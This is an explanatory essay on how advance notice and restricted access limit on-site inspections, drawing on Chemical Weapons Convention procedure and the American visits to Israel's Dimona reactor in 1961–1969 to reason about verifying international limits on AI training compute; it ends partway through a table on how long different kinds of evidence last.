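# How advance notice and restricted access limit inspections, and what this means for verifying limits on AI compute

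## What inspections are meant to establish, and the conditions states attach to them

In an on-site inspection, foreign or international officials visit a place where a state has agreed to limit some activity and check whether the state is keeping the agreement. Inspectors have checked civilian nuclear material since the 1960s, and from the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's officials examine missiles on their territory. Inspections of chemical plants followed under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans chemical weapons.

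States seldom admit inspectors without conditions. They ask for advance notice, which is how long before inspectors enter a site the inspected party learns of the visit and its location. They also ask for escorts and short visits, and they keep some rooms and records closed. Such conditions can ruin an inspection, as when American teams visited Israel's Dimona reactor in the 1960s and missed an underground plant for extracting plutonium. Inspectors would face the same problem if governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI models, because much of the evidence would be in data centres that their owners guard closely.

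### What a visit adds

Most agreements begin with a declaration, in which a state lists the sites, materials or equipment the agreement covers. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, gave both governments 45 days from its entry into force to report their warheads, missiles and delivery systems, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). A declaration alone proves very little. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, each side announced how many deployed warheads it wished to count. Neither could confirm the other's number, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, and the treaty had no agreed definition of what to count.

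States also monitor each other from outside with national technical means, which are their own satellites, radar and electronic surveillance. The United States and Russia get most of their information about compliance from these systems, which they would run with or without a treaty. But satellite photographs don't show what is inside a building or a missile. The START treaty of 1991 therefore allowed random, short-notice inspections of deployed missiles to check that a missile carried no more warheads than the shared database listed for it. Inspectors need a declared number to compare with their count, and without surveillance they would have little idea where else to look.

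Inspections are meant to find violations and to deter them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, expects its inspections to deter through "the risk of early detection", though it calls the size of the effect essentially non-quantifiable. A government that weighs only gain against risk will cheat if the gain is larger than the probability of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer if exposed. Inspections raise that probability. They also reduce the gain, because a violator who must hide has to build or alter facilities and may end up trusting the hidden weapons less. An inspection that finds nothing may therefore already have deterred a violation. But deterrence depends on what the violator expects before the visit, so a government that knows which rooms inspectors cannot enter can discount the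 risk in advance.

The IAEA splits the probability of detection into the chance that inspectors select the thing that would reveal a violation and the chance that their measurement then identifies it. Suppose a forbidden item is in one of ten rooms, inspectors may enter any three, and their instrument identifies the item nine times in ten. The chance of detection is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. Closing rooms lowers the first factor, and covering equipment or restricting instruments lowers the second. Advance notice can also lower the first, because the agency's calculation for events depends on how long the evidence lasts, and a party that has been warned may be able to remove it.

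No one expects inspections to provide certainty. In the 1970s the United States called a treaty adequately verifiable if it had high confidence of detecting "militarily significant" violations in time to respond. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to catch lesser violations too, because it held that a rival who breaks treaties at will does political harm even when it does no military harm. The Congressional Research Service judged that the two standards were much alike in practice. Under either one, a condition on inspections should be judged by how much cheating it makes possible and for how long, not just by whether it makes any possible.

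### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it should have.

Suppose an agreement limits a country to 1,000 rifles, and the government declares one warehouse containing 1,000. Inspectors open every crate, count the rifles, and match each serial number against the declared list. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because the government has another 600 rifles in a second warehouse that it never mentioned. Inspecting the first warehouse every day for a year would barely improve the inspectors' chance of finding the second. They would need other evidence, such as satellite pictures of lorries, information from an employee, or the factory's delivery records. If the records show that 1,600 rifles left the factory, 600 are unaccounted for. This use of delivery records is an example of a material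 balance, which compares what a site received with what inspectors find there or what the records show as having left.

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA's nuclear inspections concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The agency then learned of undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in states that had accepted its full inspections. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen its checks that states had declared everything.

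Two kinds of inspection correspond roughly to the two tests. A routine inspection takes place at a declared site, needs no suspicion of a violation, and mainly tests correctness. A challenge inspection takes place when another party suspects a violation and demands a visit, which may be to an undeclared site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a challenge inspection at any facility on another member's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this right as a complement to the routine system.

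### One inspection, from request to verdict

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example because the drafters wrote down nearly every step at which the two sides might disagree. The sequence below follows the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, and includes nuclear practice where the difference is useful.

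When a state requests an inspection of another state it accuses of a violation, it names the country, the site, the suspected violation and the border crossing that the team will use, and supplies the information behind its suspicion. The accused state has no say in the request. A routine inspection involves no accusation, and the inspectorate picks the site from the declared list, but states have usually helped set the terms of the visit years earlier. In routine nuclear inspections, for instance, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" fixed in a side arrangement with the state, and the IAEA must propose each inspector to the state, which can decline.

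The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, tells the accused state where the inspection team is going at least 12 hours before the team reaches the border. The state got the notice terms it wanted when it negotiated the convention.

By the time inspectors arrive, the accusing state has drawn a boundary around the site. The inspected state may reject it and propose a wider one that encloses all of the original. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's boundary stands. The inspected state must still give inspectors access to the area inside the accusing state's boundary as soon as possible, and no later than 108 hours after the team arrived in the country. Meanwhile, inspectors watch the exits, log traffic, and take air and soil samples along the boundary. They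 may inspect departing vehicles, on limited terms, but may not search people leaving the site or their private cars.

**Escorted access.** Before the inspectors enter, site staff brief them and point out the equipment, documents and areas that the staff consider sensitive. The inspectors write a plan, and the state proposes changes to it. The inspection then follows managed access rules, which let the inspected party cover parts of a site, close them or limit access to them to protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. Staff may clear papers from offices, shroud machinery and log off computers. They may ask the team to choose only a certain share of the buildings to inspect. In exceptional cases, they may admit only one inspector to a room.

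In chemical inspections, the inspection team and the state negotiate what the team may do at each place, including sampling. The state can insist that the analysis of a sample reveal only whether a listed chemical or its breakdown products are present. Nuclear inspectors have a more settled routine of comparing the operator's records with the state's reports, counting and weighing material, and checking seals and cameras.

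Inspectors record facts and leave others to judge whether a state has complied. Slides on START inspections from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show the American and Russian team chiefs signing the report together, and describe these reports as factual accounts of what occurred on site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant to the accusation they are investigating.

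**Political decision.** Governments then decide whether the findings amount to a violation. The Congressional Research Service calls this step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", since treaty language can be vague and analysis cannot remove every doubt. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that under the chemical convention the report goes to the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, and grave cases can go on to the UN Security Council or General Assembly. An accused state can still argue at this stage that the evidence is ambiguous, and any room the inspectors could not enter strengthens its argument. Deterrence can also fail at this stage if a state expects no response to a violation. During the Cold War, many American analysts believed that Washington would do nothing about a Soviet violation even if it found one, in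 which case better inspections would have made no difference.

### Why honest states and cheats make the same requests

Governments with no violations to hide also want limits on inspections. A chemical plant may use a process that competitors would pay to see. A military base that holds no forbidden weapons still holds codes, radar and war plans. Inspectors report to foreign governments or to organisations staffed largely by foreign citizens, so any state has grounds to worry about espionage. Some limits come from domestic law, and the Chemical Weapons Convention makes allowance for constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. Many governments also object, on grounds of sovereignty, to foreigners deciding which places on their territory must be opened to inspectors.

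Another fear is that inspection data could guide an attack. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp of the research institute RAND, with colleagues, acknowledge that an enemy might use a list of a country's data centres as a list of targets. They treat the danger as hypothetical, and observe that a similar one did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls the general problem a "transparency-security tradeoff", and describes it as sharpest where basic facts such as location or computing capacity would reveal something strategic.

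Compliant states normally act on these worries well before anyone accuses them. Officials used trial challenge inspections at British government sites to work out how to protect national security and intelligence secrets, according to a workshop summary from the US Office of Justice Programs. The UK government (2016) also wrote a detailed guide for chemical firms that covers inspections from the first notification to the steps after the inspectors leave.

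A state that is cheating wants many of the same conditions. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, replacing missing items with dummies, and obstructing access. Some of these take time to prepare, and all of them work better if inspectors cannot look too closely.

| Request | A compliant state's reason | A violator's reason |
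|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | To lock away unrelated secrets and make the site safe for visitors | To move, disguise or borrow material |
| A fixed, escorted route | To keep visitors away from other military work | To keep visitors away from the violation |
| Covers over equipment | To protect a design from competitors | To hide what the equipment is for |
| Limits on sampling | To protect a product's formula | To hide traces of a banned substance |
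| A veto over inspectors | To exclude suspected spies | To exclude the best specialist |

A request to cover equipment is therefore weak evidence that a state is cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of inspected states are cheating, and that 80 percent of honest states and 90 percent of cheating states ask to cover equipment. A request would then raise the probability of cheating from 5 percent to about 5.6 percent, so an inspector who treated every request as proof of cheating would mostly accuse honest states.

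The chemical convention allows covers, but a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion by other means, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. Whether the state offers a convincing substitute is more informative than its request to cover something. If honest states fail to offer one one time in ten, and cheats fail eight times in ten, a failure raises the probability of cheating in the same example from 5.6 percent to about 32 percent. That is well short of proof, and nobody knows the real rates. The convention also forbids states to use their national-security rights to hide a violation. This prohibition is of limited help, because an inspector looking at a covered machine has no direct way of knowing why someone covered it.

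### Training compute

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer feeds data to a network with a huge number of adjustable values, measures the error in its output, adjusts the values slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the cycle many times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, nearly all of them multiplications and additions, and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 percent of that rate for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. One such chip would need more than 2,700 years, so developers buy thousands of specialised chips and run them in parallel. Baker and colleagues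 define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and estimated that the most advanced projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

Some people want to state limits on AI in these units. In 2023, for example, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global cap on compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that compute is an attractive thing to limit because advanced AI needs a great deal of it and because it is physical. Chips fill buildings and are much harder to copy than algorithms or datasets, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. A ceiling in FLOP also converts into a number of chips running for a length of time, which gives inspectors something to count. However, FLOP is a crude measure of danger. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such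 as "fewer than X FLOP" may miss the harmful capabilities it was meant to prevent, and that better chips and more efficient algorithms will make violations easier every year. Counting chips also doesn't show what they were computing. A verifier would have to establish that the declared uses of the chips are the real ones, and that no large undeclared use exists in either a known data centre or an undisclosed one.

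## The American visits to Israel's Dimona reactor, 1961–1969

In late 1960 the United States discovered that Israel was building a nuclear reactor, with French help, near the town of Dimona in the Negev desert. Israel had kept the project secret for about two years. Its leaders said the reactor was for research, and from 1961 they let small teams of American scientists visit. A French company was building an underground plant there to extract plutonium, which it finished in about 1965, but every team left believing that the site had no such plant.

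A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes plutonium, which can be used as the explosive in a nuclear weapon. The plutonium stays inside the used fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium. The visitors therefore needed to know how much fuel had passed through the reactor, where that fuel was, and whether Israel could reprocess it.

Historians disagree about how many times the Americans visited Dimona. Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*, count nine teams between 1961 and 1969. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, counts six yearly inspections from 1964 to 1969. Adding the visits of 1961 and 1962 brings the total to eight.

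### The terms Kennedy asked for

The first two visits had hardly any agreed terms. The scientists who went in May 1961 reported that "nothing had been concealed from them". The September 1962 visit lasted 45 minutes. The American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, later brought this up with Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir. She replied that the Americans had chosen to leave so soon, but Barbour disagreed.

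On 2 April 1963, Barbour asked Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion to accept two visits a year with full access. Ben-Gurion spent most of the next eight weeks writing to President Kennedy about the threat from Israel's Arab neighbours and asking for security guarantees. On 27 May he offered yearly visits like the earlier ones, starting in late 1963 or early 1964.

Three American agencies found the offer inadequate: the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the CIA. A State Department memorandum of 12 June, Brubeck (1963), in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, gave the White House the conditions under which they could be "reasonably sure" how Israel was using the reactor:

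- a visit in June or July 1963;
- a second visit in June 1964;
- visits every six months after that;
- access to all of the site, and to any related plant elsewhere, such as one for making fuel or separating plutonium;
- enough time for a truly thorough examination.

The six-month interval was based on how often operators replace the fuel in such a reactor. An operator doing research would replace it about every two years, but one who wanted as much plutonium as possible for weapons would replace it about every six months. If inspectors came once a year, in January, the operator could load undeclared fuel in February, remove it in August, and have the declared fuel back in place well before the next visit. Inspectors who came every six months would be much more likely to arrive while the undeclared fuel was in the reactor. The agencies wanted the first visit in the summer because parts of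 the reactor would become inaccessible once it was running.

Even these terms did not include access to the operator's internal records. Earlier that year Algie Wells of the AEC had pointed out that ordinary safeguards inspectors check such records to account for nuclear material. He warned that visitors without them could not give any assurance that Israel was not using the material for military purposes.

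Kennedy included the proposed schedule in a letter dated 15 June and warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about the reactor. Ben-Gurion resigned before Barbour could deliver the letter. On 5 July Barbour gave almost the same letter to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, who took more than six weeks to reply. Eshkol then agreed to a visit late in 1963, before the reactor started up, and to regular visits in principle. He said he was confident that the two governments could agree on a schedule, but did not commit to two visits a year. Under Secretary of State George Ball advised Kennedy to answer as though Eshkol had accepted the American schedule, and Kennedy did not mention the disagreement in his reply. President Johnson later reminded Eshkol of a promise to allow semi-annual visits, though Eshkol had never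 made one.

The early visit did not happen either. On 5 December 1963, two weeks after Kennedy's assassination, Israel invited the Americans to come between 10 and 15 January. The American reply named three scientists and proposed dates but did not mention ground rules, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), which reprints an essay by the National Security Archive. The Israelis told the scientists over dinner, the evening before they saw the reactor, that it had first sustained a chain reaction on 26 December. The Hebrew website of Israel's own atomic energy commission gives July 1963 as the date the reactor began operating.

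### Eleven hours in January 1964

The three Americans spent more than eleven hours at Dimona on Saturday 18 January. It was the Sabbath, and the hosts had brought in three or four dozen staff to show the visitors round. Five Israeli officials usually walked with the team, along with the scientists who worked in each building. The hosts forbade photographs, which they feared might reach Egypt, and would not supply a map, but nobody objected when one visitor carefully copied a map on the wall.

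The U.S. Inspection Team (1964) reported that it did not enter about ten warehouses and garages, the medical centre, the laundry, the service building or the hostel. It reached the building for making fuel after dark, found no electricity there, and looked at part of it by flashlight. Late in the day the site's director, Manes Pratt, made clear that the visit could not continue on Sunday.

The Israelis talked openly about reprocessing. They said they had planned a pilot plant that could handle one kilogram of uranium a day, but had postponed it indefinitely because Dimona had cost more than expected and France had given them 150 grams of plutonium for experiments. They showed the team the concrete cell meant for the plant, which was behind steel doors about 15 feet high and appeared to be full of crates. Elsewhere, a scientist was developing small-scale equipment for separating plutonium.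 He seemed surprised when the team asked what would happen to the space now that there would be no pilot plant. The team concluded that not all the staff had heard about the postponement.

The team also had trouble finding out how much uranium Israel had produced. The engineer in charge of Dimona's uranium metal plant told them that a pilot plant in Haifa, built in 1958, could make three tonnes a year, which implied a stock of perhaps 15 tonnes. This agitated Pratt, who joined in the questioning, and the engineer lowered the estimate to about three tonnes in total. The next day the manager of the Haifa works gave a total of about one tonne. The team could not check how much uranium was in Dimona's tanks, because it had to rely on the Israelis' figure for the concentration of the solution.

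The three visitors wrote that nobody should assume three people "without police powers" could find skilfully concealed facilities, even in two full days. They suggested visits on two successive Saturdays, or several small groups working at the same time, but warned that even several groups would not prove the site peaceful. They still considered their conclusions valid, and the AEC told the US Intelligence Board that the team believed it had inspected "all significant facilities". On this evidence, Israel would need two or three years to build a weapon after deciding to do so, because it would first have to construct a plant to separate the plutonium.

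### Four months to arrange the 1965 visit

In late September 1964 the State Department told its embassy to propose a visit in October. Eshkol postponed the meeting. In mid-October he told Barbour there were "too many troubles these days". A few days later he bypassed the embassy and, through the presidential adviser Myer Feldman, sent Johnson a personal request to put off any visit until after the Israeli election of November 1965, because a leak might damage him politically.

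Officials in Washington thought this was a pretext. Their analysis is attached to the State Department's *Israel's Request to Defer Inspection of the Dimona Reactor* (1964). They calculated that the reactor could produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium between January 1964 and January 1966, enough for one or two test devices. A full-size reprocessing plant would cost about $20 million and take about two years to build, so Israel could have one by early 1966 if it had begun just after the last visit.

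The officials also knew that Israel had bought 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Argentina, but the reactor would need only about ten tonnes every two years for research. Israel had also paid more than the going price for uranium sold under safeguards, so it was unlikely to be just stockpiling. The analysts recognised that only an on-site inspection could determine how far Israel could separate plutonium.

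On 25 November Johnson asked for a visit within weeks and offered to postpone the following one until after the election. Around 6 December Eshkol chose the weekend of 30 January 1965 and assured Barbour, "We cannot build a nuclear weapon in two months."

The State Department now asked for proper terms for the first time. It wanted at least two days on site, full access to the reactor and other facilities, and their operating records. It also wanted the team to be free to measure for itself what the reactor had produced since the last visit, and to check where any plutonium was and what Israel was doing with it. Eshkol argued that these terms would turn the visit into an inspection and infringe Israeli sovereignty. He insisted that the Americans come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'", and Washington accepted his refusal of the terms.

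The team landed on 27 January and asked to start at Dimona on Friday afternoon. Their host, the physicist Igal Talmi, replied the next evening that starting then would mean telling many more people why the team had come. The team arrived early on Saturday instead and stayed for ten hours. By then Israel had known the date for about 55 days and had received the first request about four months earlier.

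The State Department's executive secretary, Read (1965), sent the team's draft report to the White House with a memorandum, *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*. The visitors had not seen every facility, and had cut short conversations about research, "sometimes rather rudely", to get through their minimum list. When they asked about uranium from abroad, the Israelis said the subject was outside the scope of the visit and suggested raising it through normal diplomatic channels.

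The team saw signs that the project was in trouble. The plant that made fuel was on standby and the one that made uranium metal was shutting down. Pratt had no approved budget for the coming year and said he might have to close the reactor. The Israelis blamed uncertainty over a proposed American-backed power and desalination plant, which would use a different fuel. The team found no reprocessing equipment and no near-term possibility of a weapons programme, but it still wanted visits at least once a year because the site could develop one.

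Read was less sure than the scientists. The State Department thought the scientists' findings were good enough to grant Eshkol his postponement, but it still worried that Israel might have hidden a decision to build nuclear weapons. Read noted that Israel had already concealed the reactor itself and had not allowed enough time for a thorough inspection. Israel was also buying French missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. He urged Johnson to seek full IAEA safeguards on all Israeli nuclear facilities.

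### Growing confidence in 1966 and 1967

The next team came fourteen months later, at the start of April 1966. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) states that the visitors felt they had received complete access and frank answers. They chose buildings at random and saw almost all the buildings on the site.

The visitors found no reprocessing plant and little sign of preparations to run one. The room once intended for the pilot plant was about 20 feet by 40, too small for any significant heavily shielded cells. It now held air filters and other supplies. No laboratory could handle the radioactive samples that a reprocessing plant would need to analyse, and the waste tanks were unused. According to the records, in the year after March 1965 the reactor had produced 7.8 percent of the energy it could have produced at full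 power. The Israelis also planned to leave fuel in the reactor for as long as they safely could, which makes the plutonium less suitable for weapons.

When it forwarded the report, the AEC mentioned a "bare possibility" that the reactor had produced about three kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit. It thought the reactor had most probably run so little because it was a research reactor that had been slow to get going. The team advised its successors to demand very concrete evidence if the reactor was still running so little a year later.

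The reactor was busier by the 1967 visit, which the next team attributed mainly to experiments. In its *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967), the team unanimously found "no discernible evidence" of an intention to produce material for weapons. But the visitors had asked to take smears, wiping surfaces to collect traces of radioactive material. Their host, the physicist Amos de-Shalit, checked with someone and refused, saying the original agreement ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. The visitors also had no time to open all the containers, so they could not confirm that no new uranium had arrived, but they believed the Israelis anyway. They also asked whether the French company Saint-Gobain was designing a reprocessing plant for Israel, and the Israelis denied it.

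The team called its conclusions "comforting", but there were now about 5 kilograms of plutonium in used fuel in the storage pool and about 6 more in the reactor. A modest reprocessing plant would take perhaps 12 to 18 months to build. The team wanted Americans to watch the used fuel leave for France, or at least to have proof that it had gone.

### Why the uranium balance closed

The most impressive check in 1966 was a material balance for uranium. By the team's account, Dimona had received 17.56 tonnes in finished fuel pieces from France, known as slugs, another 20.40 tonnes in French concentrate and 3.00 tonnes from Haifa. That came to 40.96 tonnes. Grouped by type, the other side of the account looked like this:

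| Where the uranium was | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Slugs in the reactor | 7.81 |
| Used slugs in the pool | 1.66 |
| Other slugs stored in the reactor building | 8.39 |
| Ingots, slag, scrap and material being processed | 13.78 |
| Slugs made at Dimona, including rejects | 6.17 |
| Process building, laboratories and waste | 2.02 |
| Losses | 1.15 |
| **Total** | **40.98** |

The two totals differed by 20 kilograms, or about 0.05 percent, but the account was less precise than this suggests. The team counted some items, including the used slugs in the pool, where a blue glow showed that they were radioactive. It saw others without counting them, such as most of the ingots, and lifted some pieces to judge their weight. It marked the laboratories, waste and losses as not observed. Most of the weights seem to have been calculated by multiplying the number of pieces by a standard weight, since 108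 ingots at 80 kilograms each make exactly the 8.64 tonnes in the account. An operator can also choose whatever figure for losses makes the totals match, because nobody can inspect a loss.

The figures for receipts were no more certain. They came from Israel's own records, though the team considered these "almost surely the original records". The account credited Haifa with 1.4 tonnes delivered in 1963, but on two different days in January 1964 the Israelis had given different figures for the plant's total output, one tonne and about three tonnes.

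However, even an accurate balance could have missed a weapons programme. It compared declared receipts with declared stocks, so uranium that Israel left out of both did not affect the result. Israel left out, for example, the 80 to 100 tonnes of concentrate it had bought from Argentina, and Joseph Tulipman, Pratt's successor as director, acted as though he had never heard of the purchase. At the State Department's rate of ten tonnes of concentrate to eight of metal, it would have made 64 to 80 tonnes of metal, far more than everything in the team's account. As with the warehouse of rifles, the team had tested whether the declarations were correct but had very little evidence about whether they were complete.

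Suppose that Israel made eight tonnes of Argentine uranium into fuel, ran it through the reactor for six months in 1965, and took it underground. In April 1966 the team would still have found 40.98 tonnes against 40.96. Only the reactor's operating history or traces left by reprocessing could have revealed the extra fuel. The team recognised part of this problem when it warned that someone could run the Argentine uranium through the reactor between visits without detection, so long as the reactor appeared to be mostly idle.

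Some indirect evidence suggests that undeclared fuel went through the reactor. Cohen and Burr report that Israel secretly assembled two nuclear devices during the war of June 1967. That April, the American team had reported 9.58 tonnes of used fuel in the pool, roughly all the declared fuel that the reactor had discharged. If both reports are right and the devices' plutonium came from Dimona, either it came from other fuel or the Israelis reprocessed the pool's fuel in the few weeks after the team left.

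### The evidence for the plant and for the deception

The underground plant became public in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave photographs and a detailed account to the London *Sunday Times*. Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy programme from 1951 to 1970, then confirmed to the newspaper that the complex had included such a plant from the start. The French journalist Pierre Péan had already written that Saint-Gobain supplied the plant, that construction ended in about 1965, and that plutonium production began in late 1965 or 1966. If Péan's dates are right, the plant was still being built when the 1964 and 1965 teams failed to find it, and was finished and probably working during the later visits.

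An Israeli document shows that in September 1963, a month after he agreed to the visits, Prime Minister Eshkol told senior cabinet colleagues how much he feared that American scientists would discover the plant.

The best-known details of how Israel hid the plant come from Seymour Hersh's book *The Samson Option* (1991) and have weaker support. Anonymous Israelis told Hersh that the visitors saw a fake control room whose instruments gave false readings of what the reactor was doing. Hersh also wrote that the plant lay 80 feet deep beneath a windowless two-storey building with a canteen, offices and storage, and that workers bricked over the lifts before each visit. According to Hersh, Floyd Culler, who was on the 1965 team and led several later ones, noted in his official reports that his teams had seen freshly plastered and painted walls.

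The American records of the visits don't establish that there was a fake control room or that lifts were bricked over, though both stories fit what Eshkol is known to have feared. The 1966 team based much of its confidence on how little the reactor had run, and false instruments would have undermined that evidence. Bricked-over lifts would explain how people could enter the building and notice nothing. But the inspections failed even if neither story is true, since the teams themselves reported refused samples, unopened containers and missing uranium.

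### Edwin Kintner's doubts

Edwin Kintner, an AEC engineer who inspected Dimona twice in the late 1960s, did not believe he had been deceived. The transcript of his January 1994 interview is *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller* (Cohen and Miller, 1994).

Kintner remembered that Dimona's director drove the team wherever it wanted to go and sent for the key if a warehouse was locked. One evening Kintner and a colleague took flashlights and a Geiger counter down a ladder 50 or 60 feet into a waste tank. The radioactivity they found was too weak to come from reprocessing waste. Kintner answered "Bullshit" when Miller told him that the reprocessing plant was already running during his visits.

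His reasons were partly technical. A reprocessing plant needs heavy shielding, many tanks and large stores of chemicals, and an underground one also needs shafts. The CIA had photographed the site from above for years during construction. A fake control room could not have produced the blue glow of the used fuel. He had also seen an Israeli film of fuel being taken to a French ship, and the CIA had confirmed that such a ship arrived in France. He had no doubt that the reactor could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons, but he had seen no sign of anyone separating it from the used fuel.

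Kintner's memory was unreliable in places. He believed that his first trip was the first technical visit. He also believed that Culler was on both trips, but State Department papers show that another scientist replaced Culler in 1969. He recalled five or six team members when the records list three. The Geiger counter he recalled also seems inconsistent with the ban on instruments that de-Shalit described in 1967, unless the Israelis had relaxed it. Kintner acknowledged that he might be wrong and that the plant could have been hidden, though he said that would have been "a miracle".

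Still, he may have correctly remembered how freely he moved around. A visitor who can enter any building he names will still miss a plant if he doesn't know which building to name, or if someone has walled up the way down to it. The film and the ship, if genuine, accounted only for fuel that Israel had declared.

### Explaining the failure

Israel had 44 days between issuing its invitation and the 1964 visit, and about 55 days the following year. That notice could have helped Israel disguise the plant, by closing up entrances, preparing the staff and adjusting instruments, but not move it, since nobody can move an excavation 80 feet deep in two months, or even in a year. Visitors who arrived without warning might have found the lifts in use, but they would still have needed permission to go inside.

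The gaps between visits probably mattered more than the advance notice. Between 1964 and 1967 they were twelve to fourteen months long, though the agencies had concluded in 1963 that anything over six months was too long. A gap of that length left time for a complete cycle of undeclared fuel.

With more hours on site, the visitors could have seen the buildings they missed in 1964 and 1965 and opened containers in 1967. Whether this would have led them to the plant depends on which account is right. In Hersh's account, Culler's teams had already been inside the right building. If so, a reason to break open a wall and the authority to do it would have helped them more than another day on site.

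Measurements had a better chance of detecting the reprocessing plant. Dissolving used fuel tends to leave traces on nearby surfaces, and the plant had probably been working for about a year by April 1967, when de-Shalit refused to allow smears. In 1964 and 1965 there was probably nothing for such a test to detect. Even in 1967 a positive result might have been ambiguous, because Dimona's laboratories had the French plutonium and handled used fuel openly, but plutonium in an office building would have been very hard to explain.

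Hersh reported that CIA photo interpreters had concluded by 1960 that Israel was digging a site for a reprocessing plant at Dimona, and had tried to measure how much earth it was removing. Culler told him that nobody had passed this on to the inspectors. The finding also seems to be missing from the government's official estimates. The National Security Archive notes that in January 1963 the intelligence agencies had "no evidence to confirm or deny" that Israel had separation facilities, and that a special estimate that May contained no better information. Kintner, whose team had spent several days being briefed at the CIA, found it strange that the agency would withhold anything from inspectors the president had sent, but he conceded that it might not have told them everything. If Hersh is right, this was perhaps the most serious of the failures, because a team that knew where the digging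 had been could have asked to see that spot. Cohen and Burr put a related failure first, which was that American intelligence never learned what French companies had agreed to supply.

The Americans also believed much of what Israel told them. Pratt had presented Dimona in 1961 as an interim step towards nuclear power. Cohen and Burr think the scientists should have asked why a small country that had just opened its first research reactor, and had no approved plan for nuclear power, needed a bigger reactor as an interim step. There were other warnings. Israel said in 1961 that it planned a reprocessing plant, in 1962 that it did not, and in 1964 that it had postponed one. The 1964 team calculated that the planned uranium production would be five or six times what the reactor needed. Robert Webber, the science attaché at the American embassy, was convinced that Israel wanted weapons and thought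 the inspectors were badly mistaken about Dimona.

The warnings were easier to discount because American analysts assumed that Israel had not yet decided to build a reprocessing plant and would need about two years once it did. Each visit that found no plant therefore seemed to show that an Israeli bomb was still at least two years away, when it should have led them to question how well the team had been able to look. The same assumption affected how the Americans thought about the French. A French company was supplying the reprocessing plant throughout this period, yet in 1964 the State Department worried that French technicians, whose presence was "a measure of safeguard", had left Dimona. The 1966 team was reassured that some had stayed until the end of 1965.

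Kennedy had obtained the visits by threatening Israel's relationship with the United States, but Johnson made no comparable threat when Eshkol rejected the terms of December 1964. Johnson had other business with Israel, and American officials also wanted to use the visits to assure President Nasser of Egypt that Dimona was peaceful. Before the 1965 team left, the State Department told its members how useful evidence of this would be. American officials therefore had a reason to welcome a clean report, even if the scientists wrote it honestly.

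Cohen and Burr call the failure "practically unavoidable", but they also think the United States might have had "a fighting chance" if it had fought for a thorough inspection. Both judgements can hold if the failure was unavoidable only under the policy the United States followed. The terms of December 1964 would probably have been most useful from 1966, once there was reprocessing to detect. Before that, someone had to find the construction site, and better intelligence would have helped more than better access.

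The restrictions had not eased by 1969, when the Americans wanted to send four people but dropped one after Israel objected. After the visit that July, the team complained to the State Department about the guidelines. The document summary *Americans Visit Dimona* records that the team had concluded that their own government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort". In September, President Nixon and Golda Meir, by then prime minister, met and reached an understanding that ended the visits.

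## Advance notice: what can change before inspectors arrive

Advance notice helps a violator if it is longer than the time needed to remove or disguise the evidence. Suppose technicians could pack up a forbidden laboratory in two days. Inspectors who gave a week's notice, or even three days', would find an empty room, but with one day's notice they would arrive when the technicians were only halfway through. The acceptable length of notice therefore depends on what evidence the inspectors are looking for.

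### How long different evidence lasts

The times in this table are rough estimates for a single site, and a well-prepared violator could beat several of them.

| Evidence | Time to remove it | A quicker way to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and computer files | Minutes to hours | Lock or encrypt them |
| Portable equipment, such as instruments or a few drums of chemicals | Hours to days | Put it in a room that is closed to visitors |
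| Installed plant, such as tanks, pipework or large magnets | Weeks to months | Cover it, or claim that it has a harmless use |
| Contamination on floors, walls and soil | Weeks to years, and perhaps never completely | Repaint, or blame a permitted activity |
| A building or an excavation | Months to years | Close off the entrances |

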